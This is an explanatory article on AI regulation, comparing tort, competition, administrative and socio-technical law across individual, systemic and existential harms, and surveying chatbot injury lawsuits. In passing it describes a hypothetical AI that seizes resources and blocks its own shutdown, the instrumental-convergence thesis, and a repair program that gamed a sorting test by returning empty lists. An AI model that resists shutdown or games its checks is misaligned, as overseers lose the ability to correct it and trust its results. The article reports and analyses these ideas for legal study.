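# AI regulation at three scales: how tort, competition, administrative and socio-technical law divide individual, systemic and existential risks

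## The three scales of AI harm and the four bodies of law

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is older than AI. A court hearing a claim over a self-driving car starts from the same accident law it applies to any other car, and a competition authority investigating an AI company works from statutes that predate the company. Legislatures have since added laws specific to AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, while in the United States most of the new law comes from the states. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 of them became law (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Journalists call nearly all of these bills "AI legislation", though one may deal with fake campaign videos and another with AI systems that escape control.

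AI harms can be sorted by scale into three levels. At the micro level, AI harms identifiable people, for example by injuring them or invading their privacy. At the macro level, it harms markets, institutions or society as a whole, and no single victim can show the full damage. The existential level covers possible harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### One harm at each level

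*Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (Petit and De Cooman, 2020) illustrates the micro level with an industrial robot that restarts abruptly and kills a worker on the factory floor. The victim is known, investigators can examine the robot, and the worker's family can sue the manufacturer for compensation. Courts have long awarded damages for deaths, even though money is a poor substitute for a person.

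Voice cloning shows how a micro harm can grow into a macro one. A fraudster who imitates a daughter's voice to get money out of her mother has one victim, who can prove her loss with a bank statement. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, focus more on the wider loss of trust, which they concede is difficult to model. Once such calls are common, people have reason to doubt any voice or face that reaches them through a device, and they grow warier of strangers. This loss is even harder to litigate, because nobody can document it as the mother can document hers, and repaying her does not restore other people's trust.

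The existential example has to be hypothetical. Developers give a very capable AI system a goal that leaves out something people care about. The system is more likely to reach that goal if it controls more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it secures both. Everyone alive suffers, and so do the generations that would have followed. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem of proving such a risk to playing a modern chess program. One can be confident that the program will not lose to a human, yet be unable to predict a single move it will make. A litigant who had to specify in advance how the AI system would cause harm would therefore fail. Compensation requires a living claimant and a court with power over whoever caused the harm, and at least one of them would be missing after a catastrophe of this kind.

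Lawmakers who write about "catastrophic risk" usually mean mass death or very large damage, with thresholds well below human extinction. Much of what their statutes cover is closer in scale to an enormous industrial accident.

### Where the levels come from

The split between micro and macro has a precedent in financial supervision. Bank supervisors traditionally practised microprudential supervision, checking whether each bank held enough capital and made sound loans. The weakness of this approach is that banks can each act prudently and still cause a crisis together. A bank that sells assets when prices fall protects itself, but when every bank sells at once, prices collapse and even sound banks fail.

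By the end of the 1970s, central bankers were using the word "macroprudential" for oversight of the financial system as a whole. In an influential speech in 2000, Andrew Crockett, general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, distinguished it from oversight of individual institutions. Governments created bodies for macroprudential oversight only after the 2008 financial crisis. The United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, and the European Systemic Risk Board began work in 2011.

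Hiring software shows why the idea also applies to AI. If one employer's program wrongly marks down an applicant, she loses one job. If most employers buy similar programs, she may lose all of them, and so may everyone like her. Arbel and colleagues similarly warn that the effects of biased systems will interact and probably compound as the systems spread, and so reach further than the prejudices of uncoordinated human managers. An inspector who audited each program separately could miss this. The analogy with financial supervision is limited, though, because financial supervision has no existential level, and because bank supervisors can add up balance sheets and capital ratios, but there is no agreed unit for adding up the harms of AI systems.

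For that, the closest model is the scheme of Petit and De Cooman. They start from externalities, the economist's word for costs or benefits that fall on people outside the activity that causes them. They sort those of AI into discrete, systemic and existential ones, which match the three levels closely, and they propose a legal response to each:

- Courts should handle discrete harms case by case, under existing law.
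- For systemic harms, such as a general loss of privacy, governments should consider new rules but try them out first, much as Japan let robot makers test their machines on public roads in special zones.
- For existential harms, governments may regulate before anyone has built the technology, preferably through international organisations. (The authors are not very hopeful about this, given the endless United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.)

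The definitions are imperfect, as Petit and De Cooman partly admit. A self-driving car that runs over a bystander causes a rare and personal accident, but it also alarms the public about the technology in general, so it fits neither the discrete nor the systemic category neatly. The definition of existential harm has a deeper problem, because it requires the harm to be improbable, in the sense that sensible people usually dismiss it as fiction. Arbel and colleagues cite surveys in which roughly half of AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent or more. Read literally, the definition would exclude a danger once experts took it seriously. The size of a harm is a better test than its credibility, and whether law should act on an unproven threat is a separate dispute.

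### Four bodies of law, four questions

The four bodies of law differ in who starts the process, what that party must show, when the law acts, and what a court or agency can order. Lawyers call law that acts before harm occurs *ex ante* and law that acts after it *ex post*.

**Tort law** lets an injured person sue the one who caused the injury, but there is no case unless a victim is willing and able to bring one. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the damage by breaching it. Under strict liability, which applies to some products and some dangerous activities, the victim need not prove carelessness. Courts act after the harm has occurred (ex post) and mostly award money, though they can sometimes order a defendant to stop. But as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, the prospect of paying later gives a company a reason to take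 care now.

**Competition law**, or antitrust in the United States, forbids cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. A public authority usually starts the case, but customers and rivals can often sue too. They must show something about the market, such as that companies agreed to fix prices or that a merger would weaken competition, so an AI product can be dangerous without breaking competition law. Authorities review large mergers ex ante and pursue cartels ex post, and orders can range from fines and damages to breaking up a company.

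**Administrative law** gives public agencies their powers and lets courts review how they use them. An agency can open a case without waiting for a victim. It must prove what the statute requires, which may be only that a company failed to file a report. If the statute requires a permit, the company must instead show that its product meets the conditions. Agencies therefore use rules and permits ex ante and penalties ex post. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski classifies the EU AI Act as risk regulation, a family of law that aims to reduce harm across the whole population, often with an expert agency overseeing compliance.

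**Socio-technical law** is a label that scholars use in different ways, not a settled branch of law like the other three. Its most useful meaning is rules that govern a technology together with the people and organisations using it. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such rules: how safe a technology is in practice depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power as well as on design, so a policy that only corrects the training data is too narrow. *Bring in the Sceptics* instead offers legal scholars the methods of science and technology studies, a field that examines how science and technology work in their social setting. Other writers use "sociotechnical" for the regulation of technological change in general.

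The four questions have answers if socio-technical law means rules for technology and its users together. The company acts first by testing and documenting its own system, and a regulator then checks the work. The regulator has to show only that the company neglected a duty. The duties apply before release and during use, and the regulator can order a correction, a withdrawal or a fine. The EU AI Act divides such duties between the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, required "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, with risk management programmes and impact assessments. Because agencies do most of the enforcement, much of socio-technical law is administrative law about technology and its users.

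### Why the levels and the laws do not pair off

The table gives a typical use of each body of law at each level. In the bottom row, the entry under tort and the permits under administrative law are proposals.

| Level | Tort law | Competition law | Administrative law | Socio-technical law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Damages for a worker's death | Damages for an overcharged customer | Inquiry into chatbots that may harm children | Human check on an automated decision |
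| Macro | Group lawsuits that pool small losses | Blocked merger or company break-up | Rules and penalties for a whole industry | Bias testing before a system goes into use |
| Existential | Extra damages after a near miss | No direct role; may limit one developer's power | Safety reports; permits for training or release | Tests for dangerous capabilities; human power to shut down |

Tort law and agencies both address harms in the top row. Several families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the products contributed to teenagers' suicides, and the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an inquiry into seven major chatbot companies. Curl and Rozenshtein list the lawsuits and the inquiry under the same heading, and the victims in both are identifiable people.

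Private lawsuits can also address systemic harms. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database, and people who sued under the privacy laws of Illinois and several other states obtained a $50 million settlement. Few of them would have found it worth suing alone. Curl and Rozenshtein worry about such cases, where each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit but the total is large. Pooling the claims partly solves this problem, but only where the law recognizes the loss.

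Tort law even has advocates at the existential level. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe while there was still somebody to pay. Arbel and colleagues value lawsuits for another reason, as an early warning of badly designed systems. They do not think lawsuits are enough. Courts are likely to be short of time and money, AI harms are often difficult to trace to a wrongdoer, and penalties may be too small to deter. So they want agencies to approve AI systems ex ante, with lawsuits as a supplement. (Economists have a more general test for choosing between the two, which turns on such things as who knows the risk and who can afford to pay.)

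### Two other ways of sorting the harms

Two American surveys sort AI harms by criteria other than scale. Arbel and colleagues, who wrote when GPT-4 was the most advanced language model, sort them partly by time. Their present harms are bias and discrimination, fraud and the loss of social trust, and invasions of privacy. Their potential future harms are unemployment and inequality, military uses, imperialism together with terrorism and totalitarianism, and threats to democracy.

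They then separate out the risks that come from AI systems themselves, which they group under the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system pursue the goals people want it to. They divide the problem into three parts. Goal specification is the difficulty of stating a goal without leaving a loophole. For example, GenProg, a program that repairs software, was given a sorting program to fix and made it return an empty list, which always counts as sorted. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and good values are independent, so a more capable system will not necessarily have better values. The most extreme risk in this group is extinction, which they consider unlikely but worth guarding against.

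Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms by kind, regardless of when they occur or how large they are. Their six categories are misinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. They do not claim that the list is complete (it leaves out environmental damage and copyright) or that the categories never overlap. For example, a company that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade privacy, raise prices and discriminate.

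Both lists include bias, privacy and jobs. Only the 2026 list has a heading for psychological harm, which lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers had by then made hard to overlook. Sorting harms by time also goes out of date quickly. Arbel and colleagues classed election deepfakes as a future harm, but by March 2026, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, more than half of American states had laws on deceptive AI campaign media.

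The largest difference concerns catastrophic risk, which Curl and Rozenshtein put under security threats, alongside phishing emails and stolen chat histories. That category fits an attacker who uses AI to help make a biological weapon, but it fits a misaligned system less well, since there may be no attacker. Their list has no separate category for misalignment.

This reflects a disagreement about whether the danger lies in the technology itself or in how it is used. Arbel and colleagues argue that many AI risks are inherent in the technology, so governments should regulate it from the research stage onwards. Curl and Rozenshtein compare an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on its application, and advise lawmakers to identify the harm first and then the actor best placed to prevent it. The comparison works well for voice cloning, where the danger depends almost entirely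 on who is calling whom and why, but poorly for a system that would resist shutdown whatever product it was in.

The literature also uses the word "systemic" in different senses. Arbel and colleagues use "systemic regulation" for rules on AI as a technology, whatever the size of the harm. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks). *Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay on the economics of AI regulation, counts alignment failure as a systemic risk but job displacement as a private harm, while Petit and De Cooman treat the replacement of factory workers by machines as a standard example of a systemic harm. A worker who loses her job to a machine has suffered a private harm, but she usually has nobody to sue, and any remedy will probably come from a legislature.

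## Choosing between liability after harm and rules before it

A legislature that wants companies to take more care can make them pay for the harm they cause, or it can order particular precautions in advance. In practice each method fails in its own way, so the choice depends mostly on which failure is worse for a given risk. If both worked perfectly, the choice would hardly matter. A company that had to pay for every accident would buy any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, and a regulator with the same information would order the same precautions.

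Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, made the comparison on four points. (Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the final version in 1984.)

1. Who knows more about the risk? A company that understands its product better than any official can choose better precautions, which favours liability. An agency that gathers information from a whole industry may know more than any one company, which favours rules.
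2. Can the company pay? The threat of damages stops working once they exceed what the company owns.
3. Will anyone sue? Victims may not know who harmed them, or may have lost too little to bother.
4. What does each system cost to run? Courts and lawyers cost money mostly after something has gone wrong, while an agency has to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

The choice between liability and regulation is easy in some cases. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives the example of a person cutting down a tree in the yard. The threat of a lawsuit is enough to make most people careful, and it costs far less than a system of tree-felling permits. For air pollution, writing good rules is cheaper than having everyone who breathes the air sue the polluters.

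Shavell thought the law had broadly made sensible choices of this kind, leaving typical accidents mainly to tort law and heavily regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. But he was describing long-established activities, and for AI, lawmakers have to apply the factors themselves.

### The company that cannot pay

Suppose an AI product has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $4 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm (0.5 percent of $1 billion), so it is worth buying. A company with a few billion dollars will buy the precaution if it has to pay for whatever harm its product causes.

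A company with only $300 million in assets will not take the precaution. If the accident happens, the company loses its $300 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $700 million. The precaution therefore saves the company only 0.5 percent of $300 million, or $1.5 million, which is less than the $4 million cost. The company would need assets of $800 million to break even on the precaution. Higher damages would not change its decision, because it already stands to lose everything. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

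A rich company may skip the precaution too, if it expects to avoid a lawsuit. With a 70 percent chance that the victims sue and win, its saving is $3.5 million, still less than the cost. (Here higher damages would help, if courts awarded them.)

A regulator could order the precaution, but would do so only if it understood the risk. Officials who believed that the precaution cut the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.7 percent would value it at $3 million, less than its $4 million cost, and leave it out of the rules. They could also require too much. If a smaller company's product could do only $400 million of harm, the same precaution would prevent $2 million of expected harm, but an industry-wide rule would make the company spend $4 million on it.

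Shavell modeled the failures of liability and regulation together in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). His regulator does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one level of care for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability falls short because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay in full. Shavell concluded that it is generally best to use both. A modest rule sets the level of care for companies that could do little harm, and the threat of damages leads more dangerous companies to take more care than the rule requires.

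### When nobody knows what a court will count as careful

Kolstad and colleagues found that rules could help even if every victim sued and every company could pay, because a company often cannot tell in advance how much care a court will demand.

In the model, *x* is the amount of precaution, *C(x)* is its cost, and *A(x)* is the remaining expected harm. Society does best where *C(x) + A(x)* is smallest. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if a court decides that *x* was too little. If the probability of that decision is *R(x)*, the company minimises *C(x) + R(x)A(x)*.

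Because *R*, the chance of having to pay at all, is less than 1, the company counts only part of the harm and has too little reason to be careful. But more precaution also lowers *R*, which benefits the company but not society, and this can lead the company to take too much care.

The $4 million precaution shows both effects, even for a company rich enough to pay in full. If the company has a 50% chance of being held liable for harm whether or not it buys the precaution, buying it cuts the expected bill from $5 million to $2.5 million. That saving is less than the price, so the company does not buy. If the company is sure that a court would hold it liable only if it skips the precaution, buying it cuts the expected bill from $10 million to zero, so the company would pay up to $10 million for something worth $5 million to society.

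Great uncertainty about the legal standard therefore leads to too little care, while slight uncertainty leads to too much. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then new, as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of slight uncertainty. General-purpose AI is much closer to genetic engineering in the 1980s, because courts have only begun to hear the first cases.

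A minimum safety rule helps when companies would otherwise take too little care, because they then know that no court will accept less than the minimum. If they were already too careful, the rule makes things worse. The minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, since the fear of lawsuits will push companies above it. A regulator should demand the ideal level only where a lawsuit has no chance of success. Kolstad and colleagues suggested two such cases: new harms that people suspect are catastrophic, and losses that many people suffer but each hardly notices.

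The result comes from a model in which the regulator makes no mistakes and enforces the rule perfectly, which removes the weakness that Shavell worried about. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out, in a comment under the same title, that the published article by Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) needed a further mild assumption. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*. They found that negligence liability alone is also inefficient when money cannot fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury.

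### The four factors at each level

At the micro level the factors mostly favour liability. When an industrial robot kills a worker, the manufacturer knows more about the robot than a visiting inspector would, it can usually pay the damages for one death, and the family knows whom to sue. The case for liability is weaker when the harm is harder to trace. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company's system it was.

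Macro harms look more like air pollution. The developer may be rich enough to pay for the damage, but that does not matter if nobody has a legal claim. Election interference by AI, for example, is hard to classify as an injury or property damage. A company that sells hiring software knows its own program best, but it cannot see what happens to applicants when most employers use similar programs, whereas an agency could collect the results from all of them. It is less clear which approach is cheaper to run. One rule costs less than a million small lawsuits, but an agency would need many inspectors to check every employer using such software.

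At the existential level, nobody could pay for the harm and probably nobody could sue. Supervision might be fairly cheap for the stakes, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. These considerations all favour rules. Knowledge does not. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes an enormous gap in expertise between these companies and almost everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic experts. Society would therefore be relying on officials to write rules for systems they understand less well than the companies do. (How much precaution they should demand when nobody can state the probability of a catastrophe is a separate dispute.)

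### What risk regulation leaves out

Lawmakers have mostly preferred rules. Early legal scholarship on AI, as Kaminski recounts it, was about what happens to accident law when a program replaces the driver, or to medical liability when one replaces the doctor. Regulators instead turned to risk regulation. They borrowed much of it from environmental law, for reasons consistent with Shavell's analysis. AI harms, like pollution, often fall on many people at once and are hard to trace to a cause. Some are still only risks of future harm, which courts do not readily compensate.

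Regulators' preferred tool is the algorithmic impact assessment, which requires a company to identify and record a system's risks before releasing it, and often to reduce them. Supporters hope that this makes companies think before they act, while critics expect companies to complete the paperwork without seriously considering the risks.

Kaminski objects to this turn on several grounds, which she calls the "policy baggage" of risk regulation. One is that regulators pay most attention to what they can measure. An agency assessing a facial recognition system will probably try to reduce the system's error rate, because it can count errors. It has no measure for what people lose when cameras can identify them wherever they go, and a more accurate system would make that loss worse. Kaminski calls this habit of repairing a technology without asking whether anyone should use it "techno-correctionism",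 a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin.

Regulators can also be too confident. Kaminski gives the example of officials who treated the risk of buried nuclear waste escaping as zero, although they knew it was uncertain. The rock turned out to have cracks that let water through, and water can carry plutonium.

Kaminski also objects that when lawmakers rely on risk regulation without tort law, injured people usually get no compensation and no hearing of their own. Regulators also lose a source of information. Lawyers seeking damages have a financial motive to find incriminating documents, and she cites research in which class actions exposed dangers that regulators had missed and pushed them to act. Without that outside pressure, she warns, an agency may stop learning or come to serve the industry it supervises.

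AI laws do not usually abolish the right to sue, but at least in the United States, people never had a clear right to sue over many failures of privacy or fairness. Kaminski therefore wants both more ways for individuals to sue or contest decisions and stronger advance rules, such as licences that an agency can revoke when harm appears. She also wants bans on products that do not work, such as hiring software that claims to detect an applicant's personality.

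She was writing in April 2023, when the EU AI Act was still a draft. Her other two main examples, from Singapore and the United States, were voluntary guidance with no penalties, so some of the weakness she found came from the lack of binding rules. Her point about compensation applies to binding rules too, because even a strict licensing agency would leave an injured person with nothing unless the law also provided a claim or a fund.

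### Gap-filler or centrepiece

The choice between liability and regulation is most actively debated for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a subsidiary role. They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, but the United States had little of it when they wrote, and tort law could help fill the gap in the meantime.

Ordinary negligence law already covers some alarming cases. If a company tests whether its model can write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines, the company may well be liable for careless containment. The result is harder to predict if a criminal uses the model to write the worm, because a court may hold the criminal responsible instead of the developer. American states already disagree about similar claims against gun manufacturers.

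Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even alongside good regulation. A court can judge each accident on its facts, without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may find it harder to influence courts across 50 states than a single agency. Tort law and regulation also reinforce each other, because courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence but usually do not treat obeying the rule as a complete defence. This gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

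Their reasons for not relying on tort law include most of Shavell's: victims who cannot prove the cause, harms too large to pay for, and losses that courts do not recognise. They add that tort law develops slowly, because a case can take years and most claims settle before a judge rules. They also describe a kind of "winner's curse", in which the company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its danger. The threat of damages has little effect on a company that does not expect an accident.

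Weil (2024) replied three months later in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He fairly summarizes their view of tort law as a "gap-filler", though they don't use that phrase. Weil sees the central problem as an externality, since developers gain from building powerful systems while strangers bear much of the risk. The textbook answer is to make the developers pay. A tax does this well for climate change, because a ton of carbon dioxide is easy to measure and its particular victims are impossible to find. With AI, Weil expects that nobody can measure the risk a developer's particular decision creates, but that people should often be able to trace the harm afterwards.

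He also argues that the problem of knowledge counts against regulators, because an agency has to estimate a model's danger before release, when it knows less than the company, while a jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way. An agency can also order only precautions that already exist, which is a serious limit when nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Under strict liability, a company that expects to pay for every harm has a reason to look for better precautions.

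This is a strong argument about knowledge, but it does not solve the problem of the company that cannot pay. For that, Weil relies on punitive damages after near misses and on compulsory insurance. A developer could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or showed enough capital of its own. Weil rightly admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid". The developer would still need permission in advance, from an insurer or from investors.

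The first limit Weil discusses in *The limits of liability* (2024) is that liability cannot give companies enough reason to fund public goods, which anyone can use without using them up and which are hard to keep from people who have not paid. Safety research is one such good. A $20 million research project might reduce expected harm by $5 million at each of six companies, for a total benefit of $30 million. But liability makes each company pay only for its own accidents, so no company would fund the project alone, since it would save only $5 million while its five rivals got the rest of the benefit free. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and private philanthropy.

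Weil makes other substantial concessions. A company that publishes its methods may help rivals catch up and so push the leaders to take less care, but no court would hold it liable for the resulting accident. Developers may move to countries with weaker liability. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. With all these exceptions, Weil's centrepiece needs a good deal of support from other policies, and the two sides are closer than the word "centrepiece" suggests. They disagree mainly about which method to rely on most and whether strict liability would discourage useful innovation.

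Ramakrishnan's view has since shifted twice. Four months after his article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that advance regulation was urgent.

Ramakrishnan now gives much more weight to a problem that the 2024 article raised briefly: liability affects what companies choose to find out. If a company tests a model and discovers a danger, the test report may later help a victim prove that the company knew, and may even expose it to punitive damages. Its lawyers may therefore consider it safer not to run the test. Ramakrishnan draws on litigation over toxic substances, where this problem is familiar. He does not think that AI companies act only from self-interest, but he sees no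 reason to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. In 2024 he and his co-authors thought that legislatures could address the problem, for example by imposing strict liability for some risks. He now doubts that any change to the liability rules would be enough.

The way a company releases a model raises the same problem, because liability can reward the riskier kind of release. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can keep records that may connect it to a cyberattack. If anyone can download the model, criminals can misuse it more easily, but victims will find that connection much harder to prove.

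This argument weakens the best case for liability, that companies know more than regulators. It also seems to contradict Kaminski, who values lawsuits because they reveal information. Both can be right, because lawsuits expose documents a company has already written but also give it a reason to write fewer in future. That is why Ramakrishnan wants a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent experts or officials checking that companies do it properly.

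Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's preference for strict liability. Weil has argued that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable for releasing a dangerous system if the developer took every available precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

His other objection concerns bankruptcy, which the $4 million precaution illustrates. Under strict liability, the precaution halves the 1 percent chance of ruin, so only a company with more than $800 million will buy it. Under negligence, if courts reliably recognise good care, a company that buys the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens. The precaution then removes the whole 1 percent chance of ruin and is worth buying for any company with more than $400 million. The company with $300 million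 still does not buy it.

Courts can recognise good care more easily if someone has described it beforehand. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that, for this reason, voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States. Courts there judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common in the industry. A company that ignores the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, may therefore have to explain why. Such standards would also reduce the uncertainty that worried Kolstad and colleagues.

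Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would go further. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers who chose to join, and those developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. This would give developers much more certainty than leaving the question to a future jury. But van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that such protection weakens the incentive to do more than the standard requires, and could freeze safety practices while they are still immature. The certifiers would also have a harder job than an ordinary regulator, because they could not set a modest minimum for preventing customer misuse and rely on the fear of lawsuits to make developers do more.

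## Lawsuits over injuries to individuals

American courts have begun to apply ordinary accident law to chatbots. Families have sued over suicides, killings and psychotic breakdowns that they blame on the products, and nine states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over similar dangers. By early December 2026 the best-known case had settled, and no jury had decided any of the others. Most of the important rulings so far concern only whether a claim may go forward, and at that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true.

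### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts: a duty of care, a breach of it (taking less care than a reasonable company would), causation, and harm of a kind that courts compensate. If the victim proves all four, the court chooses a remedy.

In a strict product liability claim, a defect takes the place of duty and breach. Two kinds of defect matter most for AI.

A **design defect** is a danger built into every copy of a product. In California, where most of the chatbot cases are pending, courts use two tests that the state Supreme Court set out in a 1978 case about a construction loader. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if it caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test helps people suing over AI because the company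 has the results of its product testing and must use them to defend the design.

**Failure to warn** covers dangers that users would not guess but that the manufacturer knew or could have known about. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which parents might have wanted to know earlier.

McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's briefing on these theories, uses the example of the lawsuit over Zane Shamblin, who killed himself at 23. His family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to a model called GPT-4o. The upgrade helps a design claim because, if the older version was safer, the company can hardly argue that a safer design was impossible.

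Lawyers usually plead several theories at once. In April 2026, a woman sued over threats that she says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to plan against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), combines ordinary negligence, defective design, two versions of failure to warn, and negligent entrustment, which is more familiar from cases about lending a car to a drunk driver. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims fail, but negligence law also covers services.

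### Duties to users and to strangers

A company that releases a product to the public owes its users some care. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, accepted this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first of the major chatbot cases. Megan Garcia had sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, and that its chatbots pushed him towards suicide.

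It is harder to say how much care a chatbot company owes. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that a church whose pastors had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to send him to a psychiatrist. A chatbot company can argue that it has even less of a duty, since it never offered counselling. The families can answer that the company, unlike the pastors, designed the conversations to keep the user talking.

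Duties to strangers are narrower still. American law generally does not require anyone to protect people from another person's crimes, except in certain special relationships. The best-known exception comes from a 1976 California decision, which requires a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone to take reasonable steps to protect that person.

The suits over Tumbler Ridge may show whether anything similar applies to AI companies. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in this small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and the shooter opened another. Lawyers for seven of the families and victims allege, on Edelson PC's page about its AI cases (2026), that OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance. But a company can know that a user's messages are alarming without knowing that the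 user will attack a school. OpenAI makes a related argument in a separate case about an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its position that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

A broad duty to report could produce far more false reports than true ones. If one user in a million is planning an attack, and a company's filter wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, the police will receive about a thousand false reports for every true one. But if the duty depends on what the company actually knew, a company can avoid it by not looking. Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that prefer not to test their models applies here too.

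### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability developed for physical objects, and courts have long refused to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected the claims of two people who needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating mushrooms they had picked. The judges held that the information in a book is not a product. But they compared aeronautical charts to a compass, which is a product, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also count as one.

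A chatbot resembles both the book and the compass. So do social media apps, and courts have already disagreed over whether to treat those as products. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products under strict liability law, but she let young users sue for negligence. A month later, the federal judge in charge of parallel lawsuits considered each feature of the apps separately and allowed some product liability claims.

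In May 2025, Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction works well for an age check but less well for a chatbot's tendency to agree with a depressed teenager. Developers create that tendency or fail to remove it in training, but it reaches the teenager only as words.

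### Free speech and Section 230

If words caused the harm, the company can invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. In 1988 a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output deserved the same protection. Conway was not persuaded at that early stage. Futurism quoted her as saying the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot).

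The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reported that the judge in Garcia's case had rejected the free-speech defence "at least for now". She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so a court with more evidence could have ruled the other way. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that helped to bring the case, overstated the ruling when it summarized it as a finding that the output is not protected speech.

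The company could still lose the case even if it won that point. In 1997 another appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, because the First Amendment does not protect knowing help with a crime. Plaintiffs would have difficulty applying that reasoning to a chatbot company because, unlike a publisher that intends to help criminals, it usually does not know what its product is writing at any particular moment.

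Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services a different defence, by stopping courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. A chatbot's answer is composed by the company's own model, not by another person. The company could still argue that the model draws on other people's text and on the user's prompts. This argument is fairly good when a chatbot repeats a web page, but poor when a teenager has confided in it for months. Character Technologies did not use Section 230 when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed, though OpenAI has listed it among its defences in another suicide case.

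Judges have also become less willing to apply Section 230 to the design of a service. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported a tentative ruling that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims about features that keep children scrolling. Most TikTok videos come from users, so a company whose model writes its own replies should find that defence even harder to use.

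### When the user acts

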